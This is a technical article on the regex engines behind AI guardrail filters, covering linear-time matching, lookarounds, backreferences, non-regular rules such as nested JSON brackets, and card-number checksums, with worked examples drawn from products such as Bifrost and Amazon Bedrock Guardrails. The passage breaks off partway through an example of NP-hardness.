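Only one of the six products below, Bifrost, documents a linear-time engine. It runs custom rules on Go's regex library and rejects patterns the library cannot handle. Google Cloud's *Regex* specifies RE2's syntax for custom rules in Sensitive Data Protection, a service that finds personal data in text, but does not name the engine that runs them. AWS does not name an engine either, nor does *Regex filters*, the manual for agentgateway, a gateway between applications and language models. The table is current as of late 2026, except for Google's entry, which relies on a page from April 2025.

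| Product | Engine or syntax named | Stated limits | O(mn) bound for one search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifrost | Go's regex library | No lookarounds or backreferences | Yes |
| Google Sensitive Data Protection | RE2 syntax, engine not named | Returns at most three capture groups | Not stated |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | None | No lookarounds, 1 to 500 characters per pattern | Not stated |
| agentgateway | None | Cannot mask streamed replies | Not stated |
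| NeMo Guardrails | Python syntax | Python's syntax allows lookarounds and backreferences | Not with Python's own module |
| Presidio | Python | Stops a search after 60 seconds by default | No, it relies on the timeout |

Amazon's limit of 500 characters says little about m, because nested counts multiply and the manual mentions no separate limit on them.

If the client asks for a streamed reply, a masking rule in agentgateway lets the matched text through unchanged, and the client receives no error. The manual advises operators to reject such replies instead.

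### Refused does not mean non-regular

A pattern whose only extra feature is lookaround always describes a regular language, whereas a pattern with backreferences can describe a non-regular one. Lists of unsupported features usually put the two features together. *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* (Çakar, Lee and Davis, 2026) is too broad when it groups both among features that "may recognize non-regular languages".

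In the simplest case, a text has to match `(?=E)F` from its first character. It must then belong both to the language of "E, then anything" and to the language of "F, then anything", and the intersection of two regular languages is regular. A negative lookahead, `(?!E)F`, requires the text to be outside the first language, and the complement of a regular language is regular too.

Linear-time engines have left out lookarounds because Thompson's construction has no step for them. Some engines accept them by switching to backtracking for any pattern that contains one, a design that Çakar and colleagues call hybrid. Such an engine has no O(mn) guarantee for those patterns, so an operator whose product accepts lookarounds should ask how it matches them.

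*Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* (Barrière and Pit-Claudel, 2024) gives the best count of how many rules this affects. Its patterns had been collected by earlier researchers from software packages and websites such as Stack Overflow. Of the 1,536,196 patterns that the paper's program could parse, 5.19% contained a lookaround. The paper gives no figure for backreferences because the parser rejected any pattern that had one. It rejected 12.5% of the whole collection for this and other reasons, so at most 12.5% of the patterns had backreferences. These patterns come from general programming, and guardrail rules may differ. As a rough guide, an operator who moves a set of rules to a linear-time engine might have to rewrite one in twenty because of lookarounds.

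### Every email address except one

In *Require Guidance to apply regex patterns AWS Bedrock guardrails*, a post on Amazon's support forum, a customer asks how to block every email address in a prompt except one support address, `feeds@domain.com`. The customer had tried several patterns with negative lookaheads. The first had this form, where ADDRESS stands for a plain email pattern:

```
^(?!feeds@domain\.com$)ADDRESS$
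```

None of them worked. The customer blamed the limits of RE2, though Amazon's manual says only that the filter does not support lookarounds. An Amazon employee asked for more details, and nobody posted a solution.

The patterns would have failed even with lookahead support. One uses `^` and `$`, which tie a match to the beginning and end of the text, so it would catch only a message that consisted entirely of an address. Another matches `feeds@domain.com` and every address outside domain.com, so as a blocking rule it would stop the one address it was meant to allow and let everyone else at domain.com through.

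A search needs word boundaries instead:

```
\b(?!feeds@domain\.com\b)[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}\b
```

This is nearly right, but it still lets `feeds@domain.com.au` through. The full stop after "com" counts as a word boundary, so the lookahead matches it as the permitted address.

Intersection and complement give an exact rule. Let A be the set of strings in the form of an email address. The rule should match every string that is in A and is not `feeds@domain.com`. An automaton for this takes four steps:

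1. Build a DFA for A. Eight states are enough: the start, one for the part before the "@", five for the stages of the domain name, and a dead state for strings that can no longer become an address.
2. Build a DFA for the permitted address. It has 16 characters, so the DFA has 17 states in a row and a dead state for anything that departs from it, or 18 in all.
3. Swap the accepting and non-accepting states of the second DFA. It now accepts everything except the permitted address. The swap would not work on an NFA, where the same text can have one path that accepts and another that fails.
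4. Run both DFAs side by side. Each state of the combined machine is a pair, one state from each DFA, and it accepts when both do.

The machine can reach only 24 of the 8 × 18 = 144 possible pairs. As long as the text agrees with the permitted address, the number of characters read determines the pair, which gives 17 pairs. After the first difference, the second DFA stays in its dead state and the first can be in any of its seven states other than the start, which gives the other 7.

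| String | Form of an address? | Different from the permitted address? | Matches the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| feeds@domain.com | yes | no | no |
| feeds@domain.com.au | yes | yes | yes |
| jane@domain.com | yes | yes | yes |
| feeds@domain | no | yes | no |

The search still needs a `\b` at each end, which adds a few more states. Without these, the search would match `feeds@domain.co` inside the permitted address, because that string looks like an address and differs from the exception.

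The combined machine in this example is small because one of the two sets has a single member. In general, combining machines multiplies their state counts, so ten machines with ten states each could require ten billion states. Complementing an NFA requires first converting it to a DFA, which can be exponentially larger. Barrière and Pit-Claudel cite a proof that even an NFA for an intersection must sometimes be exponentially larger than the pattern.

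Writing the result as an ordinary regular expression can be worse still. Varatalu, Veanes and Ernits give the example of a password that must contain a lower-case letter, a capital, a digit and a special character. Four lookaheads express this in one line. Without them, the pattern has to cover every order in which the four kinds of character can first appear. There are 24 orders for four kinds and 720 for six. A DFA only has to track which kinds have appeared so far, which takes 2^4 = 16 states.

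An Amazon customer could write the email rule out by hand, with an alternative for each place where an address can depart from the permitted one. The result would be several hundred characters long and very hard to check. A list of exceptions in ordinary code is much simpler:

```
for each address that the plain email pattern finds in the message:
    if lowercase(address) is not in the list of permitted addresses:
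        block the message
```

The plain pattern runs on any linear-time engine, and each new exception is one more entry in the list. The code must compare complete addresses, because if it deleted the text "feeds@domain.com" before running the filter, `feeds@domain.com.au` would become ".au" and pass. Amazon's filter can also report a match without acting on it, so a customer's application could read the reports and apply the list.

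### Matching lookarounds in O(mn)

A lookaround is useful when a rule depends on context that is awkward to check in code afterwards. A backtracking engine evaluates the lookaround every time a match attempt reaches it. For example, `a(?=.*c)` matches an "a" that has a "c" somewhere after it on the same line, and the engine may read the rest of the line after every "a". On a line of n "a"s, that takes about n²/2 steps.

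Barrière and Pit-Claudel's method avoids the repetition. Whether a lookaround holds at a given position depends only on the text, not on how an attempt reached that position, so the program can compute all the answers first and store them in a table with a row for each lookaround and a column for each position.

1. **Fill in the table.** For a lookbehind `(?<=E)`, the program simulates an NFA for "anything, then E" from left to right and marks every position where the NFA reaches its accepting state. For a lookahead `(?=E)`, it reverses E and reads the text from right to left. If one lookaround contains another, the program does the inner one first and uses its finished row for the outer one.
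2. **Match the main pattern.** This is Thompson's simulation with one new kind of state, which takes the place of a lookaround. An attempt can pass through it only if the table has a mark for the current position or, for a negative lookaround, only if it has none.
3. **Recover capture groups inside lookarounds.** The second step records where the winning attempt last used each lookaround. The program runs those lookarounds again from there to find their groups.

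For `a(?=.*c)` and the text "abacab", the first step reads from the right and produces this row:

| Characters before the position | Text still to come | Does `.*c` match here? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (none) | no |
| 5 | b | no |
| 4 | ab | no |
| 3 | cab | yes |
| 2 | acab | yes |
| 1 | bacab | yes |
| 0 | abacab | yes |

In the second step, the three "a"s end at positions 1, 3 and 5. The first two pass and the third does not.

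Each lookaround takes time proportional to its own length times n, and so does the main pattern. Their lengths add up to m, so the first two steps together take O(mn) time. The third step also takes O(mn), but it relies on a rule specific to JavaScript. Each new round of a loop clears the capture groups inside it, so only the last use of a lookaround can affect the result. Guardrail rules seldom need a capture group inside a lookaround, and without one the third step is unnecessary in any language.

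The table needs one entry per lookaround for every position in the text. Lookbehinds without capture groups don't need the table, because they depend only on text the program has already read. The program runs their NFAs alongside the main one, inner lookbehinds first, and keeps only their results for the current position. A filter on streamed replies could therefore keep evaluating these lookbehinds from one chunk to the next. For an unbounded lookahead, the filter may have to wait until the reply ends.

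The email exception works as a lookbehind too. The condition goes at the end of the address, where the program checks that the text it has just read is not the permitted address:

```
\b[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}\b(?<!(?<![A-Za-z0-9._%+-])feeds@domain\.com)
```

The inner lookbehind makes sure "feeds" is the whole name before the "@", so the rule still blocks `x.feeds@domain.com`. The rule also blocks `feeds@domain.com.au`, which the lookahead version missed.

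Barrière and Pit-Claudel tested their lookbehind method with `b(a(?<=ba*))*` on a "b" followed by n "a"s. Matching time grew linearly with n, whereas Chrome's usual backtracking engine took quadratic time because it read back to the "b" after every "a". They found no linear-time method for a lazy plus applied to an expression that can match the empty string, a JavaScript construction that appeared in only 50 of their 1.5 million patterns.

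### Intersection and complement in RE#

RE# has operators for both operations: `&` means that a match must satisfy both sides, and `~` means that it must not match what follows. If ADDRESS again stands for the plain email pattern, the exception rule is

```
\bADDRESS\b&~(feeds@domain\.com)
```

Varatalu, Veanes and Ernits give a similar example, a pattern for finding email addresses that are in a section headed "Valid", have no subdomain and do not belong to other.com. Each condition is a separate short pattern, so an operator can add or remove one without changing the others.

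RE# uses the expression that the rest of the text still has to match as its state, rather than building an NFA. Mathematicians call this expression a *derivative*. After an "h", the expression `hello` becomes `ello`. The engine takes the derivative of each side of `E&F`. For `~E`, it takes the derivative of E and keeps the `~`, so the second half of the email rule becomes `~(domain\.com)` after "feeds@". Each different expression becomes a state of a lazy DFA.

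Lookarounds can appear only at the edges of a match, in the form `(?<=E1)E2(?=E3)`, and none of the three parts can contain another lookaround. Varatalu explains that the engine therefore has just one kind of match end to record. If lookarounds could appear anywhere in the pattern, it would have to track separately where each one ends. A newer version relaxes the restriction on E3.

RE#'s guarantee is also weaker than O(mn). The search time is linear in n for a fixed pattern, but the number of states can grow exponentially with m. RE2 and the Rust library switch to NFA simulation when this happens, but the version of RE# in the 2024 paper could not. An operator who writes the rules can compile them into a complete DFA in advance and check its size. A service that accepts patterns from strangers would need the engine's optional limit on the number of states, which stops an oversized search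 with an error. Lookaheads can also add states, and Varatalu suggests limiting their range, for instance by replacing `a(?=.*b)` with `a(?=.{0,100}b)`.

### Which engines have adopted this

By late 2026, support for lookarounds in linear time was spreading, but mostly through experimental options and for lookbehinds:

- **V8**, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, has included Barrière and Pit-Claudel's method for lookbehinds without capture groups since about 2024. It belongs to V8's linear-time engine, which users have to turn on with a command-line flag.
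- **RE2** has a modified copy with the same feature, from the two researchers' group at EPFL in Switzerland. According to the Systems and Formalisms Lab's *Adding linear-time lookbehinds to RE2*, the change took just under 300 lines. Lookaheads remain future work.
- **Rust's** regex library received a proposal for the feature from the same group. The library's documentation still lists lookarounds as missing.
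- **Ruby** has matched lookarounds in linear time since version 3.3, according to the release notes from Ruby, provided that they contain no capture groups and no other lookarounds. It uses a backtracking engine that records what it has tried. Daloze, in *Inconsistent behaviors in Regexp lookbehind/lookahead with capture groups*, cited the same limits in a discussion of a bug in Ruby 4.0.1, a version from 2026.
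- **RE#** is open source. Its Rust version, *resharp 0.7.5*, was available by August 2026 but had not reached version 1.0.

None of the six guardrail products documents any of these additions.

An implementation can also easily lose the bound when it has to find every match, as the work on Rust's library shows. In the first version, the lookbehinds kept the search running to the end of the text after each match. After the developers fixed that, the lookbehinds still reread the text from its beginning before each new search. Each fault made the total time quadratic. The Systems and Formalisms Lab's *Adding lookbehinds to rust-lang/regex* describes the second fix, which keeps the lookbehinds' active states from one search to the next.

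For a realistic speed test, the group searched the rules of the network monitor Snort and found only five that had lookbehinds and no other unsupported feature. This suggests that supporting lookbehinds alone would not let many operators move their existing rules to a linear-time engine. On most of the benchmarks, the new code was two to five times slower than Python's backtracking module. On two, it was about 60 times slower until the group added a shortcut for lookbehinds of limited length.

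### The card-number checksum

Some rules that look like arithmetic are regular. Payment card numbers end in a check digit, which the Luhn algorithm tests. Starting from the last digit and moving left, it doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The resulting digits must add up to a multiple of 10. Canadian social insurance numbers use the same test.

An automaton reads from left to right, so it does not know which digits to double until the number ends. It can keep two running sums, both modulo 10. The sum *s* is correct if the digit just read is the last one, and *t* is the sum with that digit doubled. When another digit *d* arrives, the previous digit becomes second from the end, and the two sums change places:

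- new *s* = old *t* + *d*
- new *t* = old *s* + *d* doubled, minus 9 if the doubled digit is above 9

With ten possible values for each sum, the automaton has 100 states. It accepts when *s* is 0. No smaller DFA will do, because for any two different pairs of sums there is some continuation that makes one number valid and the other invalid. This is what happens on "4242":

| Digit read | *s* | *t* | Valid if the number ends here? |
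|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | yes |

If the last digit were 3, *s* would be 1 and the automaton would reject the number. To also require 13 to 19 digits, the automaton has to count them, which still takes fewer than 2,000 states.

The rule is hard to write because products accept patterns, not tables of states, and a regular expression for this automaton would be far too long to write or check. In code, the test is a loop of a few lines that runs only on candidates found by a simple pattern. Agentgateway's built-in card rule works this way and ignores any number that fails the test. Bifrost's ready-made rule, `\b(?:\d[ -]?){13,19}\b`, has no checksum, so it flags any run of 13 digits, including a current timestamp in milliseconds. Whatever the earlier digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits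 passes the test, so a checksum would remove about 90% of false alarms on random numbers.

The code also has to test the right digits. Suppose a user types a card number and its expiry date as "4242 4242 4242 4242 12/27". Bifrost's pattern takes as many digits as it can, so its match includes the "12". The card number alone passes the Luhn test, but it fails with "12" added because the sum then ends in 4 instead of 0. A filter that ran the test only on the whole match would leave the card number visible. To avoid this, the code can look within the match and test every stretch of 13 to 19 digits that begins and ends at the edge of a group.

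## Which patterns can no finite automaton recognise?

The automaton for the card-number checksum needs 100 states, one for each pair of sums. Some other rules would need infinitely many states, so no finite automaton exists for them. A rule that checks for well-formed JSON, a common format for tool-call arguments, is one example, because JSON arrays can be nested to any depth.

### Kinds of beginning

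An ending *distinguishes* two beginnings of a text if adding it to one gives a text in the set and adding it to the other gives a text outside the set. A DFA for the set must be in different states after reading two such beginnings, which is why the DFA for `(a|b)*a(a|b){k}` needs so many states.

Two beginnings are of the same kind if no ending distinguishes them. In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a set of strings is regular exactly when it has finitely many kinds of beginning. The smallest DFA for such a set has one state for each kind. The set of texts that contain two digits followed by a hyphen has four kinds, one for each state of the DFA described earlier.

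A DFA with finitely many states can separate only finitely many kinds, which proves one direction. For the other, if there are finitely many kinds, a DFA with one state for each kind recognises the set. Reading a character takes all beginnings of one kind to a single kind, because if some ending distinguished two of them after the character, the character plus that ending would have distinguished them before it. The accepting states are the kinds whose members already belong to the set.

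To show that a set of strings is not regular, it is enough to find infinitely many prefixes such that, for any two of them, some ending completes one to a string in the set but not the other. Chekuri (2021) adds in *A Note on Proving Non-Regularity via Fooling Sets* that finite collections of such prefixes are also enough, provided they can be made arbitrarily large.

### Nested arrays, matching tags and repeated passages

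The standard example is a^n b^n, the set of texts with some number of "a"s followed by the same number of "b"s. (Here n is that number, not the length of the text.) The proof in University of Illinois' *Proving Nonregularity* compares beginnings that consist only of the first letter:

| Beginning | Add "b" | Add "bb" | Add "bbb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | in the set | not in the set | not in the set |
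| aa | not in the set | in the set | not in the set |
| aaa | not in the set | not in the set | in the set |

Adding i "b"s completes a run of i "a"s but not a run of any other length. Each length of run is therefore a different kind, so there are infinitely many kinds.

The same proof works for balanced brackets, with "[" in place of "a" and "]" in place of "b". It also covers JSON, because `[]`, `[[]]` and `[[[]]]` are all valid JSON, and removing a bracket from any of them makes it invalid. An operator therefore cannot use a regular expression to reject every tool call with malformed arguments.

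No finite automaton can check that a closing tag matches its opening tag if the tag can have any name. Suppose a rule should accept `<note>text</note>` but not `<note>text</memo>`. Each name requires a different ending, so the automaton would need a separate state for each name it might have read. XML puts no limit on the length of names, so it would need infinitely many states even if tags never nest. With a fixed list of names and no nesting, the rule is regular, because the pattern can have one alternative per name.

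A model sometimes writes the same passage twice in a row. The set of texts that consist of a passage w followed by an exact copy of it is called the copy language, or ww. There are 26^k passages of k lower-case letters, and adding w to one of them gives a text in the copy language only if that passage is w itself. An automaton must therefore be in a different state after reading each of the 26^k passages. Since k has no limit, no finite automaton can recognise the copy language.

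### The pumping lemma

Textbooks more often prove these results with the *pumping lemma*, which relies on the fact that an automaton must repeat a state if it reads a long enough text. Suppose a DFA with p states accepts a text of at least p characters. Then it is possible to split the text into three parts, x, y and z, so that:

- y is not empty
- x and y together have at most p characters
- the DFA also accepts xz, xyyz, xyyyz and so on, with any number of copies of y.

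This holds because a DFA with p states makes p + 1 state visits, including the start, while reading the first p characters, so it visits some state twice. The text it reads between those two visits is y. Leaving out or repeating y brings the DFA to the same state before it reads z.

Suppose a DFA with p states recognises a^n b^n. It must accept p "a"s followed by p "b"s. Since x and y fit within the first p characters, y consists only of "a"s. The DFA therefore also accepts xz, which is a contradiction because xz has fewer "a"s than "b"s.

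The lemma also shows that any DFA with 1,000 states meant to check for balanced brackets gives a wrong answer on some text of at most 2,000 characters. It either rejects 1,000 opening brackets followed by 1,000 closing ones, or accepts the same text with some of the opening brackets removed.

The pumping lemma can prove that a set is not regular but, unlike the Myhill–Nerode criterion, it cannot prove that a set is regular, because some non-regular sets also satisfy it. One example is the set of texts made of "a"s, then "b"s, then "c"s, where a text with exactly one "a" must have equally many "b"s and "c"s. In a text with exactly one "a", y can be that "a", and the condition no longer applies once it is removed or repeated. But the beginnings "ab", "abb", "abbb" and so on are all of different kinds, so the set is not regular.

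### Backreferences match copies, not nesting

Backreferences let a regex match some languages that are not regular. For example, `(.*)\1` describes the copy language (any string written twice) if the whole text has to match. But backreferences do not let a regex match nested brackets, because a backreference can only repeat the text that a group captured, and `]]]` is not a repeat of `[[[`.

In *A Formal Study of Practical Regular Expressions*, Salomaa, Campeanu and Yu (2003) proved a pumping lemma for regexes with backreferences. The lemma implies that these regexes cannot recognise a^n b^n. *On Pattern Expression Languages* (Câmpeanu and Santean, 2006) gives its exact form. Any long enough text in the language of such a regex has a non-empty piece y near the beginning, and perhaps further copies of y later on. If every copy is repeated the same number of times, the text stays in the language.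 In a text of N "a"s followed by N "b"s, where N is the constant in the lemma, y lies within the first N characters, so y and its copies contain only "a"s. Repeating them adds "a"s but no "b"s, so the new text is not in a^n b^n.

*Addressing an Open Problem on Regex* (Câmpeanu and Santean, 2007) proves that, for any regex with backreferences and any regular expression, some regex with backreferences matches exactly the texts that both match. The result for brackets follows from this theorem. If a regex with backreferences could describe balanced brackets, combining it with `\[*\]*` would give one for n opening brackets followed by n closing brackets, which is a^n b^n in other characters.

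The same theorem also implies that regexes with backreferences cannot match palindromes, texts that read the same in both directions. People had disagreed about this, but those who believed such a regex existed could not produce one, and those who believed it was impossible had no proof because the pumping lemma alone was too weak.

Some regex engines can match nested brackets because they have features that finite automata lack. In PCRE, `\[([^\[\]]|(?R))*\]` matches balanced brackets because `(?R)` applies the whole pattern recursively. .NET has *balancing groups*, which use a stack. One group adds an entry at each opening bracket, another removes one at each closing bracket, and a final condition checks that the stack is empty.

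Recursion gives a regex the power of a context-free grammar, the kind of grammar that describes the nested structure of most programming languages. It cannot match copies, however, because the copy language is not context-free, as Nogami and Terauchi (2025), in *Efficient Matching of Some Fundamental Regular Expressions with Backreferences*, point out. Each feature can therefore do something that the other cannot:

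| Set of texts | Regular expression | With backreferences | With recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| a^n b^n, balanced brackets | no | no | yes |
| Palindromes | no | no | yes |
| Copy language ww | no | yes | no |
| A tag with any name, closed by the same name, no nesting | no | yes | no |

XML with arbitrary names and nested tags needs both features.

The limit on backreferences no longer applies if the regex also has lookaheads. *Regular Expressions with Backreferences and Lookaheads Capture NLOG*, a paper from 2024, characterises the combination. NLOG is the class of problems that a nondeterministic program can solve with an amount of memory proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. A counter for "a"s and "b"s fits in that much memory. In Java or PCRE, this regex matches a^n b^n for n of at least 1:

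```
^(?:a(?=a*(\1?+b)))+\1$
```

At each "a", the lookahead skips the remaining "a"s and captures one more "b" than before. After the last "a", the final `\1` must match all the captured "b"s and reach the end of the text. Lookaheads alone would not be enough, since they don't let regular expressions recognise any additional languages.

### Backreferences that an operator can remove

A backreference does not always make a rule non-regular. This one accepts social security numbers with hyphens, spaces or no separators, as long as both separators are the same:

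```
\d{3}([- ]?)\d{2}\1\d{4}
```

The group can capture only three things, so the operator can write one alternative for each and run the rule on a linear-time engine:

```
\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}|\d{3} \d{2} \d{4}|\d{9}
```

This works whenever the group has a short list of possible values, but there is no general method. Freydenberger proved in *Extended Regular Expressions* that no algorithm can always decide whether a regex with backreferences describes a regular language, even if it has only one capture group. There is also no computable limit on how much longer the equivalent regular expression without backreferences might be.

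The answer also depends on whether the rule has to match the whole text or only part of it. Freydenberger gives the example of searching a text of "a"s and "b"s for any passage that is immediately followed by a copy of itself. Every text of four or more of these letters contains such a passage, so the set of matching texts is regular even though the pattern uses a backreference.

Similarly, a text contains a balanced bracket group exactly when it contains one with no brackets inside. A blocking rule can therefore use `\[[^\[\]]*\]` instead of the recursive PCRE pattern and trigger on the same texts. This substitution doesn't work for a masking rule, which has to find where the outer group ends.

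### Nesting to a fixed depth

Nesting becomes regular once its depth is limited. With one type of bracket and a limit of d levels, the automaton only has to count the unclosed brackets, from 0 to d. This takes d + 1 *live* states, from which the text can still be balanced within the limit, and one dead state for texts that can no longer be.

With two types of bracket, such as the square brackets and braces in JSON, a count of open brackets is no longer enough. After `[{`, the next closing bracket must be `}`, and after `{[` it must be `]`, although two brackets are open in both cases. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a DFA in which each live state stands for a complete sequence of unclosed brackets. With at most d brackets open at once, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^d = 2^(d+1) − 1 such sequences. The automaton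 needs a separate state for each, because the closing brackets that complete one sequence do not complete any other.

| Depth limit | Live states, one type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 121 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,047 | 88,573 |
| 20 | 21 | 2,097,151 | 5,230,176,601 |

JSON also allows brackets inside quoted strings, where they do not count. To ignore them, the automaton must track whether it is inside a string and whether it has just read a backslash, which triples the number of live states.

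The pattern grows in the same way. For one type of bracket, the pattern `[^()]*` allows no brackets, and each further level wraps the current pattern P as `([^()]|\(P\))*`. Each level adds five symbols, so a limit of four levels takes 22 symbols. With two types, the new pattern needs one copy of P inside round brackets and another inside square brackets, so its length roughly doubles at each level. Four levels take 152 symbols, and 20 levels take about 10.5 million.

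A limit of four levels therefore takes little computation, and it may be enough for tool calls with simple arguments. The operator should first check how deeply the arguments in real calls are nested, because the filter will reject any valid argument that goes deeper than four levels.

### A repeated five-letter word

A pattern that requires a repeated string is regular if the string's length is limited, but recognising it takes a much larger automaton. The regex `([a-z]{5})\1` matches any five lower-case letters followed by the same five letters. An NFA needs at least 26^5 = 11,881,376 states to recognise this pattern.

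The proof uses a theorem from Glaister and Shallit (1996), *A lower bound technique for the size of nondeterministic finite automata*. Suppose we have a list of pairs, each made of a beginning and an ending, such that joining any beginning to its own ending gives a text in the set, but joining it to another pair's ending does not. Then every NFA that recognises the set has at least as many states as there are pairs.

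For each pair, we choose a path on which the NFA accepts the completed text and note the NFA's state after it reads the beginning. If two pairs had the same state, the NFA could read the beginning of one pair, reach that state, and then follow the other pair's path through its ending. It would then accept a text outside the set, so each pair must have its own state.

For the repeated word, we pair each of the 26^5 possible five-letter words with itself. Joining two different words, as in "applegrape", never produces a repeat. The bound also holds for a search, because a match has ten letters and so must span the whole of a ten-letter text.

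The number is so large because a single automaton has to store all five letters at once. Five separate automata could each compare one letter with the letter five places later, using about 700 live states in total, if the program already has the starting position of the ten letters. Combining them into one automaton multiplies the 26 possibilities for each letter, giving 26⁵ combinations.

The theorem also applies to nested brackets, if each sequence of opening brackets is paired with the closing brackets that complete it. With two types of bracket and a limit of 20 levels, even an NFA needs 2,097,151 states. Thompson's construction turns a regular expression of m symbols into an NFA with at most m + 1 states, so any regular expression for this rule must have at least 2,097,150 symbols. Rust's regex library has a default size limit of about 10.5 million bytes, which would leave five bytes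 per state.

### Why a message limit rarely helps

If a filter refuses messages above a certain length, only finitely many messages are left to check. Every finite set of strings is regular, so every rule on those messages is regular in principle, although its automaton may be far too large to build.

With a limit of 10,000 characters, an automaton needs only 5,001 live states to recognise balanced brackets of one type, because a text with more than 5,000 open brackets cannot close them all within the limit. This is feasible, although a counter in ordinary code is simpler. Two types of bracket require more than 10^1505 states. Even with a limit of 40 characters, two types can nest 20 levels deep and require 2.1 million states. Recognising a message that consists of two copies of a 5,000-letter passage requires more than 10^7000 states.

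Some regular patterns need automata too large to build. One example is a rule that flags any reply containing the same passage of at least 50 characters twice, without overlap. The rule is regular even with no limit on reply length, because any longer repeated passage contains a repeated passage of exactly 50 characters. However, its automaton needs more than 10^70 states, by the same argument as for five-letter words.

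### What a regular approximation gets wrong

An operator can still approximate a non-regular rule with a regular expression, but the expression will miss some texts that the rule should catch, flag some harmless ones, or both. It will always make infinitely many such errors, however many exceptions the operator adds. If there were only finitely many, the operator could add or remove those texts one by one and obtain an exact regular expression, which does not exist for a non-regular rule.

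Suppose a rule should mask a secret list of numbers but leave the text after it visible:

```
secret=[4,[5,6],7] ok=[8]
```

Here are three attempts:

```
lazy:       secret=\[.*?\]
greedy:     secret=\[.*\]
two-level:  secret=\[[^\[\]]*(\[[^\[\]]*\][^\[\]]*)*\]
```

The lazy pattern stops at the first closing bracket, the greedy pattern continues to the last one, and the two-level pattern allows one list inside another. This is what the user can still see, first for the text above and then for one with a third level:

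| Pattern | `secret=[4,[5,6],7] ok=[8]` | `secret=[4,[5,[6]],7] ok=[8]` |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | `,7] ok=[8]` | `],7] ok=[8]` |
| Greedy | nothing | nothing |
| Two-level | `ok=[8]` | the whole text |

The lazy pattern leaves part of the secret visible, and the greedy pattern hides harmless text. The two-level pattern works correctly on the left but finds no match on the right, so anyone who can influence the format of the list can defeat it by adding a pair of brackets.

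A fallback can make the filter hide too much text instead of revealing a deeply nested list. In an engine that follows Perl's rule of taking the first alternative that matches, the operator can add `|secret=\[.*` to the end of the two-level pattern and let the dot match line breaks. In the unusual case that the list is too deep for the first alternative, the second masks everything from "secret" to the end of the text. A POSIX engine takes the longest match, so the filter would hide too much every time.

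The errors are reversed if the pattern describes what a filter should *allow*. Such a pattern blocks harmless texts if it is too narrow and lets bad ones through if it is too broad. Ilchev, Kiskinov and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrametric Convergence of Guarded Automata and Applications to Structural Input Validation*, propose a filter of this kind for values that a web application puts into database queries. They build a narrow automaton that accepts only well-formed values and a broad one that accepts all well-formed values and some others, so any value the broad one rejects is not well-formed. Both automata have a depth limit, so the filter deliberately rejects valid values that nest too deeply.

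Their construction also describes only a single chain of nested brackets, such as `((1))`, with no two groups side by side. They suggest adding a loop to allow `(1)+(2)`, but a loop around the whole automaton would still not allow `((1)+(2))`, where another pair of brackets encloses both groups. An automaton for all balanced texts up to the depth limit accepts this and needs fewer states. With two types of bracket and a limit of four levels, it needs 32 states, including the dead one. The automaton for single chains needs 47 because it also has to record whether closing has begun.

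Ilchev and colleagues argue that a depth limit would also stop complex database attacks, since these often nest deeply. But their example attack has only four levels, and they assume that legitimate values can have three or four, so a limit of four would not reject that attack for its depth.

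## What does it cost to match backreferences?

Thompson's algorithm can merge attempts in the same NFA state because the state alone determines what they can still match. With a backreference, what an attempt can still match also depends on what a group captured earlier, so two attempts in the same state may need to match different text next.

Suppose an engine searches "banana-na" with `([a-z]+)-\1`. Once it has read the hyphen, six attempts have reached the backreference, one starting at each letter of "banana". They have captured "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a". The remaining text is "na", so only the fifth attempt can succeed. Thompson's program would keep whichever attempt arrived first, and could miss the match "na-na". A correct matcher has to keep all six, and the number of possible captures grows with the text.

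### Counting configurations

The standard algorithm still merges attempts, but only if their captures are also the same. Let k be the number of *variables*, the groups that backreferences refer to. A *configuration* consists of an NFA state, a position in the text, and the start and end of the text that each variable has captured. There are O(m) states, n + 1 positions and O(n²) possible captures for each variable, so there are O(m × n^(1+2k)) configurations.

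The program begins with the start state and marks each configuration it reaches, so it never processes one twice. It handles most configurations as Thompson's program does, by reading a character or following a split. When it reaches a bracket of a group, it records the current position. When it reaches a backreference, it checks whether the captured text comes next and, if so, skips past it. Each configuration leads to at most two others.

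Comparing the captured text one character at a time could take n steps for each configuration. The program can instead build a table of how many consecutive characters match starting from any two positions i and j. It fills in the table from the end of the text. The entry is 0 if the characters at i and j differ, and otherwise one more than the entry for i + 1 and j + 1. Building the table takes O(n²) time, and each comparison is then a single lookup. Nogami and Terauchi point out that such an index reduces the total time from O(m × n^(2k+2)) to O(m × n^(2k+1)).

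For a pattern of length 20 and a text of only 1,000 characters, the bound grows as follows. The times assume 65 million steps per second, the rate estimated earlier for Rust's library.

| Variables | Bound on steps | Time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^4 | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 1 | 2 × 10^10 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 2 × 10^16 | 10 years |

Some patterns are much easier to match than their number of variables suggests. Nogami and Terauchi describe work by Markus Schmid in which the exponent in the running time depends on how many captures the program must store at once. In `(a*)\1(b*)\2`, it can discard the first capture before it makes the second, but in `(a*)(b*)\1\2` it must store both at once. They also cite a linear-time algorithm for *deterministic* patterns, in which the next character always determines the next step.

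### When a stranger writes the pattern

For a fixed k, the running time is polynomial in n. If the pattern is part of the input, k can grow too, and Alfred Aho proved that the matching problem is *NP-complete* in that case. This means a proposed match is quick to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

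To prove this kind of hardness, it is enough to turn a known NP-complete problem into a matching problem. The following example simplifies a construction by Kumabe and Uezato. Five districts, a to e, lie in a row. A city wants to build two fire stations so that every district has a station either in it or next door. The text lists the districts, then an @ sign, then for each district the places where a station would serve it:

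```
text:     abcde@ab,abc,bcd,cde,de,
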